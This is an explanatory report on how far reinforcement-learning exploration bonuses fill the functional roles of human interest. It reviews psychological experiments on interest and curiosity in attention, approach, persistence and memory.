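# How much of the functional role of human interest do exploration bonuses fill?

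## Interest, exploration bonuses and what it means to fill a functional role

Interest is the state of being engaged by something, such as a puzzle or a chapter about volcanoes. Psychologists study it because it affects what people attend to and what they learn. An exploration bonus is an extra reward that an artificial agent's learning system computes and adds to the reward for its task, so that the agent tries things it would otherwise leave alone. Engineers often call such bonuses "curiosity", and sometimes "interest". Whether these names fit depends on what interest does in people, what the bonuses do in agents, and how closely the two must match before it makes sense to say that an agent is interested in something.

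### Interest and its neighbours

In *Interest, Psychology Of*, Renninger and Pozos-Brewer (2015) use "interest" for both a psychological state of engagement and a fairly lasting predisposition to return to particular content, such as mathematics. In this report, "interest" means the momentary state, and "individual interest" means the lasting disposition, which some psychologists call personal interest.

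An individual interest in chess is a disposition, which a person has even while asleep. In *From situational interest and state curiosity to personal interest*, Yan, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe this disposition as a potential to re-engage that still needs a trigger in the moment, such as an unfamiliar opening. They build on a four-phase model by the psychologists Suzanne Hidi and K. Ann Renninger. In that model, something first triggers interest, repeated contact maintains it, the person later starts seeking out the subject unprompted, and the pursuit eventually sustains itself, though many episodes of interest never get that far.

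Curiosity is the desire to find something out. Yan and colleagues trace it to a gap that people notice in their own knowledge, and it subsides when the gap closes. On their account, interest starts mainly from features of the thing itself, such as novelty or coherence, and continues after any single question is answered. A reader of a murder mystery may stop being curious about the killer on the last page but remain interested in the book. Curiosity can also be unpleasant, because it involves not knowing, while interest is mostly pleasant once it is under way. Yan and colleagues also link curiosity to dopamine circuits and interest to opioid systems, but this claim is less secure. Tang, Renninger and colleagues (2022), in *The differences and similarities between curiosity and interest*, note that later publications have questioned it because the biological roots of the two overlap.

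Tang and colleagues pooled 24 studies with 4,817 participants and found an average correlation of 0.53 between curiosity scales and interest scales. Correlations in single studies ranged from −0.32 to 0.98. Much of that spread probably comes from the questionnaires. For example, one scale of science curiosity includes the item "Science magazines and stories are interesting", so its scores would almost certainly correlate with interest. Schmidt and Rotgans built a questionnaire in 2020 from the items that researchers use most often and concluded that curiosity and interest were the same thing. Tang and colleagues reply that some items, such as wanting to learn more about a topic, could measure either.

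To get around the questionnaires, Tang and colleagues used smartphones to ask 59 high-school students in Helsinki about their feelings at random moments over two weeks, and collected 1,689 reports. Students felt interested in 88.8% of the moments when they felt curious, but curious in only 54.65% of the moments when they felt interested. Tang and colleagues conclude that curiosity is a special case of interest that concerns acquiring knowledge. The asymmetry is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because students reported interest in roughly 71% of all moments and curiosity in roughly 44%, and the more common feeling will always accompany the less common one more often than the reverse. The figures do support a moderate link between the two, since interest was present in 89% of curious moments and 71% of moments overall.

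Many experiments measure curiosity before an answer rather than interest in the answer, so their results are only indirect evidence about interest. For example, a participant reads a trivia question, rates how curious they are to know the answer, and only then learns it. Ratings of curiosity and interest can also predict different behaviour. In *Curiosity shapes spatial exploration and cognitive map formation in humans*, people who were more curious before entering a virtual room wandered more widely through it, while how interesting they rated the room after leaving was associated with how much they had looked around.

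Surprise is easier to separate from interest. According to Noba's *Knowledge Emotions*, a teaching module on the emotions that help people learn, surprise needs only an unexpected event, while interest needs novelty and a sense that one can understand the thing. Surprise also tends to be brief, whereas interest can keep people learning for years. People who hear a loud crash, for example, stop, turn towards it, work out within a couple of seconds whether it is dangerous, and go back to what they were doing.

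Pleasure is more closely tied to interest, but the two are still distinct. The Helsinki students reported enjoyment in about 85% of the moments when they were interested. They also reported boredom in nearly 19% of those moments, which may show how rough such ratings are. Yan and colleagues allow that interest can begin with confusion or even shock.

### Reinforcement learning and the bonus

Reinforcement learning uses reward to train an agent, which is a program that acts in some environment. Reward is a number the agent receives after an action. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes the policy as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent accumulates more reward over time.

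Some actions lead to reward only later, such as walking away from a locked exit to fetch a key. Most algorithms therefore also learn a value estimate, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains as the reward that an agent can expect to accumulate from a given state onwards. An agent may also have a world model, which predicts what its actions will bring about. Agents without one find good policies by trial and error alone.

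In this framework the reward function is the only thing that shapes behaviour, as *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) points out, and trouble follows when reward is rare. If an agent must find a key, carry it through two rooms and open a door before any reward arrives, random action will almost never produce the whole sequence, and until it does there is nothing to learn from. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual remedy, which is to train the agent on a total reward

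r = r_task + β·r_bonus

where r_task is the reward for the task, r_bonus is the exploration bonus and β is a number that sets how much the bonus counts. Suppose that a familiar exit pays a task reward of 1, while an unopened door pays no task reward but a bonus of 4. With β at 0.1 the door is worth 0.4 and training favours the exit. With β at 0.5 the door is worth 2 and training favours the door, at least until the bonus shrinks. Kayal and colleagues took their values of β from earlier work or tried several and kept the best, so the strength of the bonus is an engineering choice.

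Three kinds of bonus are the main candidates for comparison with interest, and *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) treats all three as forms of curiosity:

- A surprise bonus grows with the error or improbability of the agent's prediction.
- An information-gain bonus equals how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works, "beliefs" being the probabilities that it assigns to different possibilities.
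- A learning-progress bonus equals how much the agent's predictions or skills have recently improved.

An agent rewarded for surprise can become fixated on a television showing random static, which keeps surprising it even when it has nothing left to learn from it. Engineers call this the noisy-TV problem. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes an information-gain bonus as instead drawing the agent to places where it is uncertain what will happen, so that its world model improves. Other bonuses reward visiting rarely seen states, acting unpredictably or acquiring distinct skills.

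We can learn very little about what a bonus does from its name. One of the methods that Kayal and colleagues tested is called the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and its bonus is the error in the agent's prediction of the result of its own action. In the terms above, that is a surprise bonus. People can be surprised without being curious or interested, so the name is no evidence that the module does what curiosity does.

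### Functional roles, realization and purpose

The functional role of a state is the set of its typical causes and its typical effects on other states and on behaviour. For example, something is a smoke alarm if smoke sets it off and it then makes a loud noise. A state or mechanism realizes a role if it plays that role in a given system. Different mechanisms can realize the same role in different systems, as when one smoke alarm detects smoke with a beam of light and another with a weak current through ionised air.

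A watchman who shouts when he smells smoke also fills the role of a smoke alarm, if the role is described only as making noise in response to smoke. He doesn't fill it if the description also requires a chirp when the battery runs low. Philosophers call the amount of detail in such a description its grain, and they disagree about which grain decides whether a system has a mental state. Mental states are harder to describe than alarms because so many of their effects are on other mental states. Interest, for example, affects what a person remembers and wants, and through these what the person does later.

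The word "function" can mean either a causal role or a purpose, which causes confusion between disciplines. A smoke alarm's purpose is to save lives, but its causal role is to turn smoke into noise, which it does even in an empty warehouse where there is no one to save. When Noba's module refers to functionalist theories of emotion, it means theories about how emotions were adaptive in evolutionary history. Functionalism in the philosophy of mind is about causes and effects, whether or not they serve a purpose.

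Interest can have strong immediate effects on behavior even if its benefits come much later. Silvia (2001), in *Interest and Interests*, calls it a capricious emotion with few, if any, immediate adaptive functions. Unlike fear, which gets a person away from a snake, interest on Silvia's view is useful over the long term because it builds knowledge and diversifies skills and experience. A child's interest in a beetle can make the child watch it, follow it and stay with it for the next ten minutes, even if the benefit takes twenty years to arrive.

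*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* proposes that the primary function of intrinsic motivation (the wider family to which exploration bonuses belong) is to develop world models that let an agent adapt to new tasks with little or no practice. This is close to Silvia's long-term goals, but two things can serve the same purpose without playing the same functional role. A school timetable also cultivates knowledge and diversifies skills, and nobody thinks that a timetable is interested. Whether a bonus plays the role of interest depends on what triggers it and what it changes.

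### The five roles and three ways to fill them

Five parts of the functional role of interest are specific enough to look for in an agent. Psychologists routinely report most of them. Yan and colleagues write that interested students give more attention, persist longer and acquire better knowledge. According to Noba's module, exploration is the primary effect of interest, and people remember interesting sentences more easily. But reviews like these often don't distinguish the momentary state from the individual interest, so the evidence for each role needs checking separately.

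| Role | In a person | What would count in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Directing attention | Looks at or thinks about the interesting thing and neglects its surroundings | Processes some inputs more than others because of the bonus |
| Driving approach | Goes up to it, opens it, asks about it | Takes actions that lead to it |
| Sustaining persistence | Keeps at it when it is hard or unrewarded | Keeps at it while no task reward arrives |
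| Strengthening memory | Remembers it better later | Retains it better than things it met equally often |
| Fading with mastery | Loses interest in a particular thing once it is understood | Bonus and behaviour both decline as the agent learns |

When interest in a particular thing fades, interest in the wider subject may continue. A chess player tires of a puzzle once it is solved but still loves chess. Yan and colleagues describe how deeper knowledge lets people notice gaps that a beginner would miss, so mastery may even strengthen individual interest.

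An exploration bonus is only a number, and an agent needs other components to look at things and remember them. The fair comparison is therefore between a person and the whole agent, including its policy, its world model and any memory it has. Human interest likewise relies on eyes, muscles and memory systems that exist for other reasons. Comparing whole agents risks crediting the bonus with what another component does, so it matters how an agent comes to fill a role.

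Some exploration bonuses fade as the agent learns, without a separate rule for boredom. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a clear example, a bonus based on information gain. As an agent gathers experience, its beliefs about how its environment works become more certain, so each new observation changes them less and the bonus shrinks. In the limit, the agent's value estimates approach those it would have had with the task reward alone.

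Other roles depend on behaviour that training on the bonus produces. A prediction error does not itself move a robot, but if approaching unfamiliar objects has repeatedly earned a bonus, training makes the robot more likely to approach them. The agent then fills the role through its policy. Filling a role this way is less secure, because it depends on the training having worked.

An agent also fills some roles only because designers add a separate part. For example, they might give it a store of past experience that replays surprising events more often than dull ones. The agent as a whole could then fill the memory role by retaining surprising events better, but mainly because of the store. One way to check is to retrain the same agent with the bonus turned off (β = 0). If it still remembers surprising events just as well, the bonus did not strengthen its memory.

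## Experiments on attention, approach and persistence in people

Engineers can retrain an agent without its exploration bonus, but nobody can remove a person's interest in the same way. Researchers can come closest by making some material more interesting than the rest and testing whether people treat it differently. Most instead ask people how curious or interested they are and check whether the ratings correlate with behaviour, which doesn't show what causes what. If visitors who look closely at a museum also rate it as more interesting, for example, looking closely may have caused their interest.

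### Attention

Infants cannot rate their interest, so psychologists record how long they look at things. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven to eight months a series of animations in which a patterned box repeatedly opened to reveal either a toy or nothing. Each animation had its own probability of the toy appearing, from 0 to 100%. It ended once the infant had looked away for a full second, or after 60 seconds.

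Kidd and colleagues calculated how surprising each event would be to an imagined observer who starts with no preference between the possibilities and counts what happens. If the toy has appeared k times in n openings, the observer gives it a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of appearing at the next one. An event with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. If the toy appears in all of the first four openings, a fifth appearance has a probability of 5/6 and a surprise of 0.26 bits, while an empty box has a probability of 1/6 and a surprise of 2.58 bits. Infants were least likely to look away at around 1.25 bits, a probability of about 42%, and looked away more often when events were more predictable or more surprising.

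The effect was small and barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Each standard-deviation increase in the squared distance from average surprise raised the chance of looking away by about 5%. Kidd and colleagues then tested 30 infants with three boxes that each hid a different toy. The increase was 31%, or 43% when the imagined observer also kept track of which toy tended to follow which. The larger effect makes the pattern more credible, although the analysis did not account for differences between individual infants. The researchers also discarded more than a fifth of the trials in each experiment because the eye tracker lost track of the infant's eyes.

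Moderate surprise might attract infants in its own right, or because moderately surprising events tend to teach them something. Poli, Serino and colleagues, in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, used a task that can distinguish these explanations. Eight-month-olds saw a shape vanish from the middle of a screen and reappear in one of four places. In some sequences it always reappeared in the same place, and in others it did so 80% or 60% of the time.

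Before the first trial each place has a probability of 25%, so the surprise is 2 bits wherever the shape turns up. An observer who counts in the same way as before, but with four possibilities, then raises the probability of that place to 40% and lowers each of the others to 20%. The information gain measures how far the probabilities have moved, and comes to

0.4·log₂(0.4/0.25) + 3 × 0.2·log₂(0.2/0.25) ≈ 0.078 bits.

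Now suppose that after 14 trials the shape has appeared ten times in one place, twice in another and once in each of the remaining two. If it next appears in one of the places where it has appeared only once, the surprise is about 3.2 bits, more than for the opening event. But the observer's probabilities barely change, and the information gain is only about 0.014 bits, less than for the opening event.

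Infants' looking followed information gain more closely than surprise. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) reports that information gain was the strongest predictor in the original experiment. The researchers pooled the original infants with 40 more who had done the same task, leaving a usable sample of 60. These infants looked longer when an event offered more information (p = 0.002), while surprise made no significant difference (p = 0.37). They were also 180 milliseconds faster to look at the shape when it appeared in its usual place, so they had learned the pattern. Unlike in the original experiment, infants also looked longer at less predictable sequences. Because the samples overlap, the later result is more an extension of the original than an independent replication.

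De Boer and colleagues call this sensitivity to information gain "curiosity". It looks at least as much like interest, because the infants were looking at something already in front of them and may have had no question in mind. Eight-month-olds can't tell us which it was. Because the researchers manipulated the material, their experiments show that what infants can learn from a thing affects how long they look at it, but we can only infer that interest produces the effect.

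Adults can report how they feel, and the virtual-room experiments in *Curiosity shapes spatial exploration and cognitive map formation in humans* made use of this. Students at Cardiff University, 28 in one experiment and 60 in another, stood on a virtual pier, read a label such as "Library" on the building ahead and rated their curiosity about the room from 1 to 10. They then explored it for as long as they liked, which was about half a minute on average, and rated their interest on leaving. The researchers divided the floor of each room into half-metre squares and the directions in which a student could face into 648 cells. They then calculated how evenly each student had spread their time:

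spread = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ / log₂ k

where pⱼ is the share of time in cell j and k is the number of cells. A student who never moves scores 0, and one who divides their time equally between all the cells scores 1.

Each extra point of curiosity was associated with about 0.006 more spread across the floor in the smaller experiment and 0.004 more in the larger one, but had no clear relation to the spread in the directions students faced. Each extra point of interest was associated with about 0.005 more spread in the directions students faced in the smaller experiment and 0.006 more in the larger one and, if anything, with slightly less spread across the floor. These effects are small, since going from 1 to 10 on the interest scale would add only about 0.05. But the link between interest and looking around appeared in both experiments and remained after adjusting for the type of room.

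Students rated their interest at the end, so looking around may have caused their interest rather than resulted from it. Facing in many directions is also a loose measure of attention, because someone who spent the whole visit fascinated by a single painting would score close to zero.

The evidence suggests that infants look longer at things because they can learn from them. In adults, it shows only a correlation between looking around a room more and later calling it interesting. Neither result shows that interested people neglect their surroundings, which is also part of directing attention.

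### Approach

Giving something up to learn useless information is stronger evidence of approach than walking into a virtual room, which takes almost no effort. In *The wick in the candle of learning* (2009), participants spent more of a scarce resource, either tokens or waiting time, on the trivia answers they were more curious about. In *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information*, which borrowed this procedure, participants rated 20 questions and then chose, for each one, between waiting 5 to 25 seconds for the answer and skipping it for good. In *Real or bogus*, 55% of participants were willing to pay money to learn which lottery had determined their payoff, though knowing this could not change it.

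Waiting time is an ambiguous measure of how much people value an answer. In *Curiosity and the desire for agency*, Metcalfe, Kennedy-Pyers and Vuorre (2021) gave students at Columbia University trivia questions whose answers they could see at any time by pressing a button. In an experiment with 24 students, they waited 4.19 seconds on average when they were curious and 3.08 seconds when they were not, although simply valuing the answer more should have made them press sooner. When curious, they also asked for more hints, each of which revealed one letter of the answer (3.27 compared with 2.02). Metcalfe and colleagues conclude that curious people want to work the answer out for themselves. If so, people in other experiments may have spent some of the waiting time thinking, rather than just putting up with a delay to get the answer. But this can't explain why people spend tokens or risk an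 electric shock.

Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, showed 32 people videos of magic tricks and pictures of food. Participants rated how curious they were about the secret of each trick, or how much they wanted to eat the food. They then saw a wheel of fortune that gave them between a one-in-six and a five-in-six chance of winning, and chose whether to play. Winning improved their chances of getting the secret or the food at the end of the session, while losing meant they could expect more of an electric shock. Each extra rating point multiplied the odds of playing by about 3.2 for magic tricks and 3.1 for food, so curiosity changed decisions about as much as appetite did.

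Lau and colleagues also tested whether curiosity makes people feel luckier, by asking 29 new participants to estimate their chances of winning before they decided whether to gamble. The estimates followed the odds on the wheel and hardly varied with curiosity, and the data favoured a model of the estimates that left curiosity out by well over 100 to 1. Another 61 people made the same kind of choice in a brain scanner, about half of them with trivia questions instead of magic tricks. They too gambled more often when they were more curious, though this time food had a stronger effect than curiosity. The striatum, a brain region involved in reward, was more active when people accepted a gamble, whether for food or to satisfy their curiosity. Lau and colleagues warn that the striatum has other functions too, so the scans are weaker evidence than the choices.

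Nobody in these experiments received a shock during or after the gambles. Participants had felt sample shocks beforehand, up to a level that was uncomfortable but not painful. Of those asked later, 89% rated their expectation of a shock at 3 or more out of 5. Most of them therefore believed they might get a shock, though a fairly mild one.

In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) offered 40 adults information in exchange for painful heat on the forearm. The heat came at three levels, averaging 38.3, 42.0 and 45.8°C, which participants had rated as low, moderate and high pain. Before each flip of a virtual coin, they could accept the heat to learn which side carried which prize, and therefore how much they had won. They received the winnings either way, and declining the heat did not shorten the task. They still accepted high pain in nearly half of the trials.

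These people accepted painful heat to get news about their own money, which is quite different from being interested in volcanoes. Bode and colleagues varied the prizes, which gives some idea of the motive. Widening the gap between the two prizes by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of accepting pain by about 2.6, as one would expect if people wanted to resolve uncertainty. Raising the average prize by one standard deviation multiplied the odds by about 1.9, so some people may also have wanted to savour good news. *Curiosity or savouring* likewise reports that information seeking depends on both how uncertain an outcome is and how good or bad it is. Scores on a curiosity questionnaire did not predict who accepted the heat, but more anxious people accepted low pain more often, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.33 for two measures of anxiety. This suggests that some participants wanted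 relief from not knowing.

People also seek answers that may upset them, so the prospect of good news can't be their only motive. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong urge to find out what would have happened if one had chosen an option one turned down, even though the answer can bring regret.

In all of these experiments on paying, waiting and pain, the researchers measured curiosity by asking about it or inferred it from people's choices. Bode and colleagues manipulated uncertainty, but nobody manipulated interest. The experiments support a strong claim about curiosity, that people will pay, wait or endure pain for answers that are of no use to them. They support a similar claim about interest only indirectly. Curious people are usually interested as well, as the smartphone reports from Helsinki suggest, so interest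 was probably present in many of these decisions. But in the virtual rooms, where researchers measured both, only curiosity was associated with wider roaming.

### Persistence

Someone who waits 20 seconds for an answer tolerates a delay without persisting at an activity. A test of persistence needs an activity that people could easily stop.

By that standard, Metcalfe and colleagues provide better evidence than the waiting experiments. Their students could stop trying at any moment by pressing the button, and they earned course credit for taking part whether or not they worked out the answers. When curious, they kept going for about a second longer. The difference was still similar (0.84 seconds) in a further experiment that excluded every question whose answer the students said they already knew.

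In all three experiments, however, curiosity did not significantly increase the time students spent studying an answer once it was on the screen. This fits the idea that curiosity subsides when a gap in knowledge closes, although a one-word answer offers very little to study. Researchers need richer material to test whether interest keeps people studying after that point.

Unlike the researchers who studied trivia and lotteries, Chen, Carlson and colleagues (2025) manipulated how interesting the material was in *Age-Related Changes in Curiosity*. They showed photographs to 68 young and 65 older adults, who rated their curiosity about the story behind each one. Participants then chose some of the photographs, read part of the accompanying story, which the researchers had made either interesting or boring, and rated how curious they were about the rest. These later ratings were 2.90 points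 higher after an interesting story than after a boring one (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 3.18), but only 1.51 points higher when participants had been curious about the photograph beforehand. The effect of the story was a little over half as large in older adults as in young adults, and older adults' later ratings stayed closer to their initial ones.

Participants also rated the interesting stories about 3 points more interesting than the others, so the manipulation worked. Because Chen and colleagues controlled which stories were interesting, they have good evidence that interest in what one is reading causes curiosity about what comes next. Interest could plausibly sustain persistence this way, by giving readers a reason to turn each page. But a high rating for wanting to read on doesn't show that someone would do so, since many people want to finish a long novel and never do.

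Researchers have recorded the behaviour itself in infants. An infant could end a sequence of boxes or shapes by looking away, and Poli and colleagues found that progress in learning helped to explain how long infants stayed with a sequence. In the larger sample of de Boer and colleagues, infants watched an average of 8 of the 15 trials in each sequence they began, or about half a minute at four seconds a trial. This is a kind of persistence, but watching shapes from a caregiver's lap is easy, and the infants had little else to do.

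The virtual rooms could have provided a test in adults, because students were free to leave whenever they liked. But the researchers adjusted for time in the room when they analysed movement, so their main results don't show whether interested students stayed longer.

These experiments therefore give weaker support for persistence than for approach. Curiosity keeps people working at a question for about a second longer, and interesting material makes them want to continue. The claim that interest keeps people at something difficult for an hour is much bigger. The best test would be to make the same hard task more interesting for some people than for others, let everyone quit when they like, and time how long they last.

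## Experiments on interest and memory in people

People who are curious about a trivia question are more likely to remember the answer days later. Most of the evidence comes from the trivia paradigm, in which people rate their curiosity about a question, wait, see the answer, and later take an unexpected memory test.

### Remembering the answers

In *States of Curiosity Modulate Hippocampus-Dependent Learning via the Dopaminergic Circuit*, Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath (2014) showed participants trivia questions. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how confident they were that they knew each answer and how curious they were to learn it. The researchers dropped any question that a participant was sure they could answer, and kept going until each participant had 56 low-curiosity questions (rated 1 to 3 for curiosity) and 56 high-curiosity ones (rated 4 to 6). Participants then saw each question again,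 waited 14 seconds and saw the answer. On average, about an hour later, they tried to write down the answers from memory.

The first group recalled 70.6% of the answers to high-curiosity questions and 54.1% of the answers to low-curiosity ones. A second group, tested the next day, recalled 45.9% and 28.1%. Because the researchers sorted the questions by each person's own ratings, the same question could count as high-curiosity for one participant and low-curiosity for another. This makes it less likely that the high-curiosity answers were easier to remember regardless of curiosity.

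*The wick in the candle of learning* describes an earlier version with a longer delay. Twelve of 16 students at Caltech came back after 11 to 16 days and earned 25 cents for each answer they recalled. To measure new learning, the researchers looked only at questions that students had first guessed wrongly. Students remembered more answers to the third of the questions that had made them most curious than to the third that had made them least curious. The difference was large (a standardised effect size of 1.11), though with 12 people its true size is very uncertain. Curiosity still predicted recall after the researchers adjusted for students' confidence in their guesses. This adjustment matters because students were most curious when they thought they had about an even chance of being right, and half-known answers may be easier to learn.

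Other researchers have replicated the result many times. In *Curiosity and surprise differentially affect memory depending on age*, Sobczak, Steiger and colleagues (2025) found it in two experiments with a total of 135 young and older adults. In *Integrating lines of research on children's curiosity-driven learning*, van Schijndel and Jansen (2025) found it in 32 children aged 10 to 12, even after controlling for how much the children thought they already knew. The link between curiosity and recall is well established, but it is a correlation between recall and curiosity ratings.

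### Interest in the answer

People can be curious about a question but bored by its answer, or the reverse. McGillivray, Murayama and Castel (2015), in *Thirst for Knowledge*, measured curiosity and interest separately. They asked 24 young and 24 older adults 60 obscure questions, such as which product is second only to oil in world trade. Participants rated their curiosity from 1 to 10, saw the answer (coffee) for six seconds, and then rated how interesting they found it.

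The researchers tested half of the answers about an hour later and the other half by phone after a week. Recall fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. When they entered all the ratings into one model, only interest in the answer, not curiosity, independently predicted memory. After a week, each extra point of interest multiplied the odds of recall by 1.17 in young adults and 1.30 in older adults. For a young adult with a 50% chance of recalling an answer, five more points of interest would correspond to a chance of about 69%.

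*The Role of Interest in Memory for Trivia Questions* (2019), which draws on a large database of responses, similarly reports that interest before seeing the answer was related to memory a week later, but mostly because it was correlated with interest in the answer itself. In *Curiosity in younger and older adults* (2026), Cyr, Hirsch and colleagues instead asked how satisfying people found each answer. Satisfaction predicted recall, and so did the difference between satisfaction and earlier curiosity, but curiosity alone did not.

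So although most of these researchers write about curiosity, their experiments are better evidence about interest than the experiments on paying and waiting. But they don't establish that interest causes the better memory. The coffee drinker already knows a lot about coffee, which could make the answer both more interesting and easier to remember. People may also find an answer interesting partly because they sense that they will remember it. McGillivray and colleagues asked participants to predict whether they would remember each answer. When they added these predictions to the model, interest no longer predicted memory, except in older adults after a week. This result is hard to interpret because interest also influenced the predictions.

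People don't need any particular knowledge to be amazed by a magic trick, so tricks avoid some of the problems with trivia. In *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli* (2024), Meliss, Tsuchiyagaito and colleagues showed 36 silent videos of tricks to 205 people across three experiments. After each video, participants estimated how many people in a hundred could work out the secret and rated how curious they had been while watching. Half the participants expected a bonus for accurate estimates. A week later, everyone took a surprise test on what had happened in the tricks.

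Each extra point of curiosity about a trick, on a seven-point scale, multiplied the odds of confidently recognising what had happened by 1.09 and of recalling it by 1.10. The effect is modest, since going from the bottom of the scale to the top would raise the odds of confident recognition by only about two thirds, but it appeared even though participants were not trying to memorise anything. Curiosity had no significant effect on overall recognition, which included hesitant answers and lucky guesses. Expecting a monetary bonus also improved confident recognition, but the effect of curiosity was about the same with and without it. Participants rated their curiosity after watching, so the ratings probably reflect interest in the trick as well as a desire to know its secret.

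### Memory for unrelated things

If interest strengthens whatever a person is storing at the time, it should help them remember things unrelated to what interests them. Gruber and colleagues tested this by showing a face in the middle of the 14-second wait for each answer. Participants judged whether that person would be likely to know the answer, and later tried to pick out the faces they had seen from a mix of old and new ones. Their score was the share of old faces they recognised minus the share of new faces they mistook for old ones. It was 42.4% for faces shown while participants were highly curious and 38.2% for the rest.

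This effect is much less well established than the one for answers. The researchers used a one-sided test (p = 0.032), and a two-sided test would have given p of about 0.06. In the group tested the next day, curiosity improved recognition only for faces people were confident about. Padulo, Marascia and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity Killed the Cat but Not Memory*, found a small benefit for faces in 90 adults (p = 0.03). But Sobczak and colleagues found no benefit in either of their experiments, and their data were about four to five times more likely if curiosity had no effect on overall recognition than if it had one. Van Schijndel and Jansen describe an earlier experiment in which curiosity improved children's and adolescents' memory for the answers but not for the unrelated material.

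Timing might explain some of the disagreement. *Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory* reports that the benefit depends on how soon the face follows the question. However, Sobczak and colleagues showed the faces only four seconds into the wait.

*States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts* (Keller, Salvi and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect with material more like schoolwork. The researchers replaced the faces with facts about science, English or history and gave 239 people a surprise multiple-choice test on them. One group read each fact straight after rating their curiosity, another four seconds later, and a third after seeing the trivia answer. All three groups scored roughly four to five percentage points lower on facts that accompanied high-curiosity questions. The researchers had chosen the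 high- and low-curiosity questions in advance, using another group's ratings, so they came closer than most to manipulating curiosity.

Keller and colleagues suggest that an intriguing question competes with the fact for attention. Memory for a face may suffer less because looking at a face uses different mental resources from thinking about a celebrity's middle name. The impairment in the third group is harder to explain as impatience for the answer, because those people already had the answer. Perhaps they were still thinking about it.

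Chen and colleagues found a benefit that was limited in another way, to what participants had chosen to read about. Participants chose one photograph from each pair and read its story. They were not measurably better at recognising pairs that had made them curious than other pairs. But when they did recognise a pair, they were about three percentage points better at remembering which photograph's story they had read if the pair had made them curious (p = 0.03).

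### Dopamine and the hippocampus

Gruber and colleagues scanned their first group's brains while people saw each question, waited and saw the answer. When a question appeared, activity rose with curiosity in the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum, and in a midbrain region that supplies dopamine to other areas. Activity in these regions did not rise with curiosity when the answer appeared. For high-curiosity questions, activity in the nucleus accumbens during the wait was greater when people later remembered the answer. The right hippocampus, a region important for forming memories of events, showed a similar pattern. For low-curiosity questions, only midbrain activity predicted memory.

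This activity would matter most for the faces, because people knew nothing about a face before it appeared. Averaged across the group, activity before the face did not reliably predict the benefit of curiosity. But participants who gained more from curiosity tended to be those whose activity during high-curiosity waits better predicted their memory for the face. The correlations were 0.62 for the left midbrain and 0.49 for the right hippocampus. With only 19 people, a few unusual participants can strongly affect these correlations, and the midbrain correlation fell to 0.38 when the researchers used participants' ranks instead of their raw scores.

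Gruber and colleagues propose that the question makes the midbrain release dopamine into the hippocampus, where it triggers the production of proteins that neurons need to make newly strengthened connections last. This would preserve memories that would otherwise fade, including memories of unrelated things that happen at about the same time. If this is right, interest strengthens memory storage directly.

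Several steps in this explanation are uncertain. Brain scanners of this kind track blood oxygen and cannot measure dopamine. *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation* points out that midbrain activity also accompanies the release of other chemical messengers. The hippocampus may also get some of its dopamine from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of neurons in the brainstem. Tsetsenis, Broussard and Dani (2023), in *Dopaminergic regulation of hippocampal plasticity, learning, and memory*, call the source of this dopamine controversial. Chen and colleagues scanned the locus coeruleus, but its condition did not predict how much curiosity improved people's memory.

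Researchers also don't always find the brain activity that the dopamine explanation relies on. *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children* reports no difference in nucleus accumbens or hippocampus activity between high and low curiosity during learning. Meliss and colleagues measured how similarly people's brains responded to the same tricks, and linked curiosity itself to areas that deal with uncertainty and attention rather than to the reward network. However, activity in the hippocampus, midbrain and striatum was related to how much curiosity improved a person's memory, so their results partly fit that explanation.

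### Attention or storage

Interest might improve memory because people pay more attention to what interests them. *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory* allows for both this explanation and a direct effect on memory storage. It cites an eye-tracking experiment in which people who were more curious looked sooner at the place where the answer would appear.

Gruber and colleagues doubt that attention is the whole explanation. They argue that if curiosity worked only by drawing attention to the answer, it should make people worse at remembering the faces, which were a distraction. In their experiments, it made people slightly better. This was a good argument in 2014, but Keller and colleagues have since found such an impairment with school facts, and Sobczak and colleagues found no benefit for faces. Curiosity may still have a small direct effect on memory storage that competition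 for attention can cancel out, but the benefit for unrelated items, which was the best evidence for a direct effect, is now weak evidence.

In *Motivation to Learn*, participants deliberately studied trivia answers, for a fixed time in one experiment and for as long as they liked in another. Curiosity improved memory a week later, and offering rewards for correct answers did not undermine the benefit. A fixed time rules out longer study as the explanation, but it doesn't settle why curiosity helped, because people can think very differently about an answer in the same six seconds.

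If interest helps memories survive, its effect should grow with the delay before the test, as other memories fade. In the experiments by Gruber and colleagues, the odds of recalling a high-curiosity answer were about 2.0 times those of recalling a low-curiosity one when people were tested the same day, and about 2.2 times when they were tested the next day. The effect barely grew, though this compares different groups of people. McGillivray and colleagues found that the effect of interest shrank over a week in young adults and grew in older ones, but the difference between the age groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

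A sharper test would make people curious only after they have learned something unrelated. Keller and colleagues suggest that curiosity might strengthen the earlier memories once they have had time to consolidate. If it did, attention during learning could not explain the effect.

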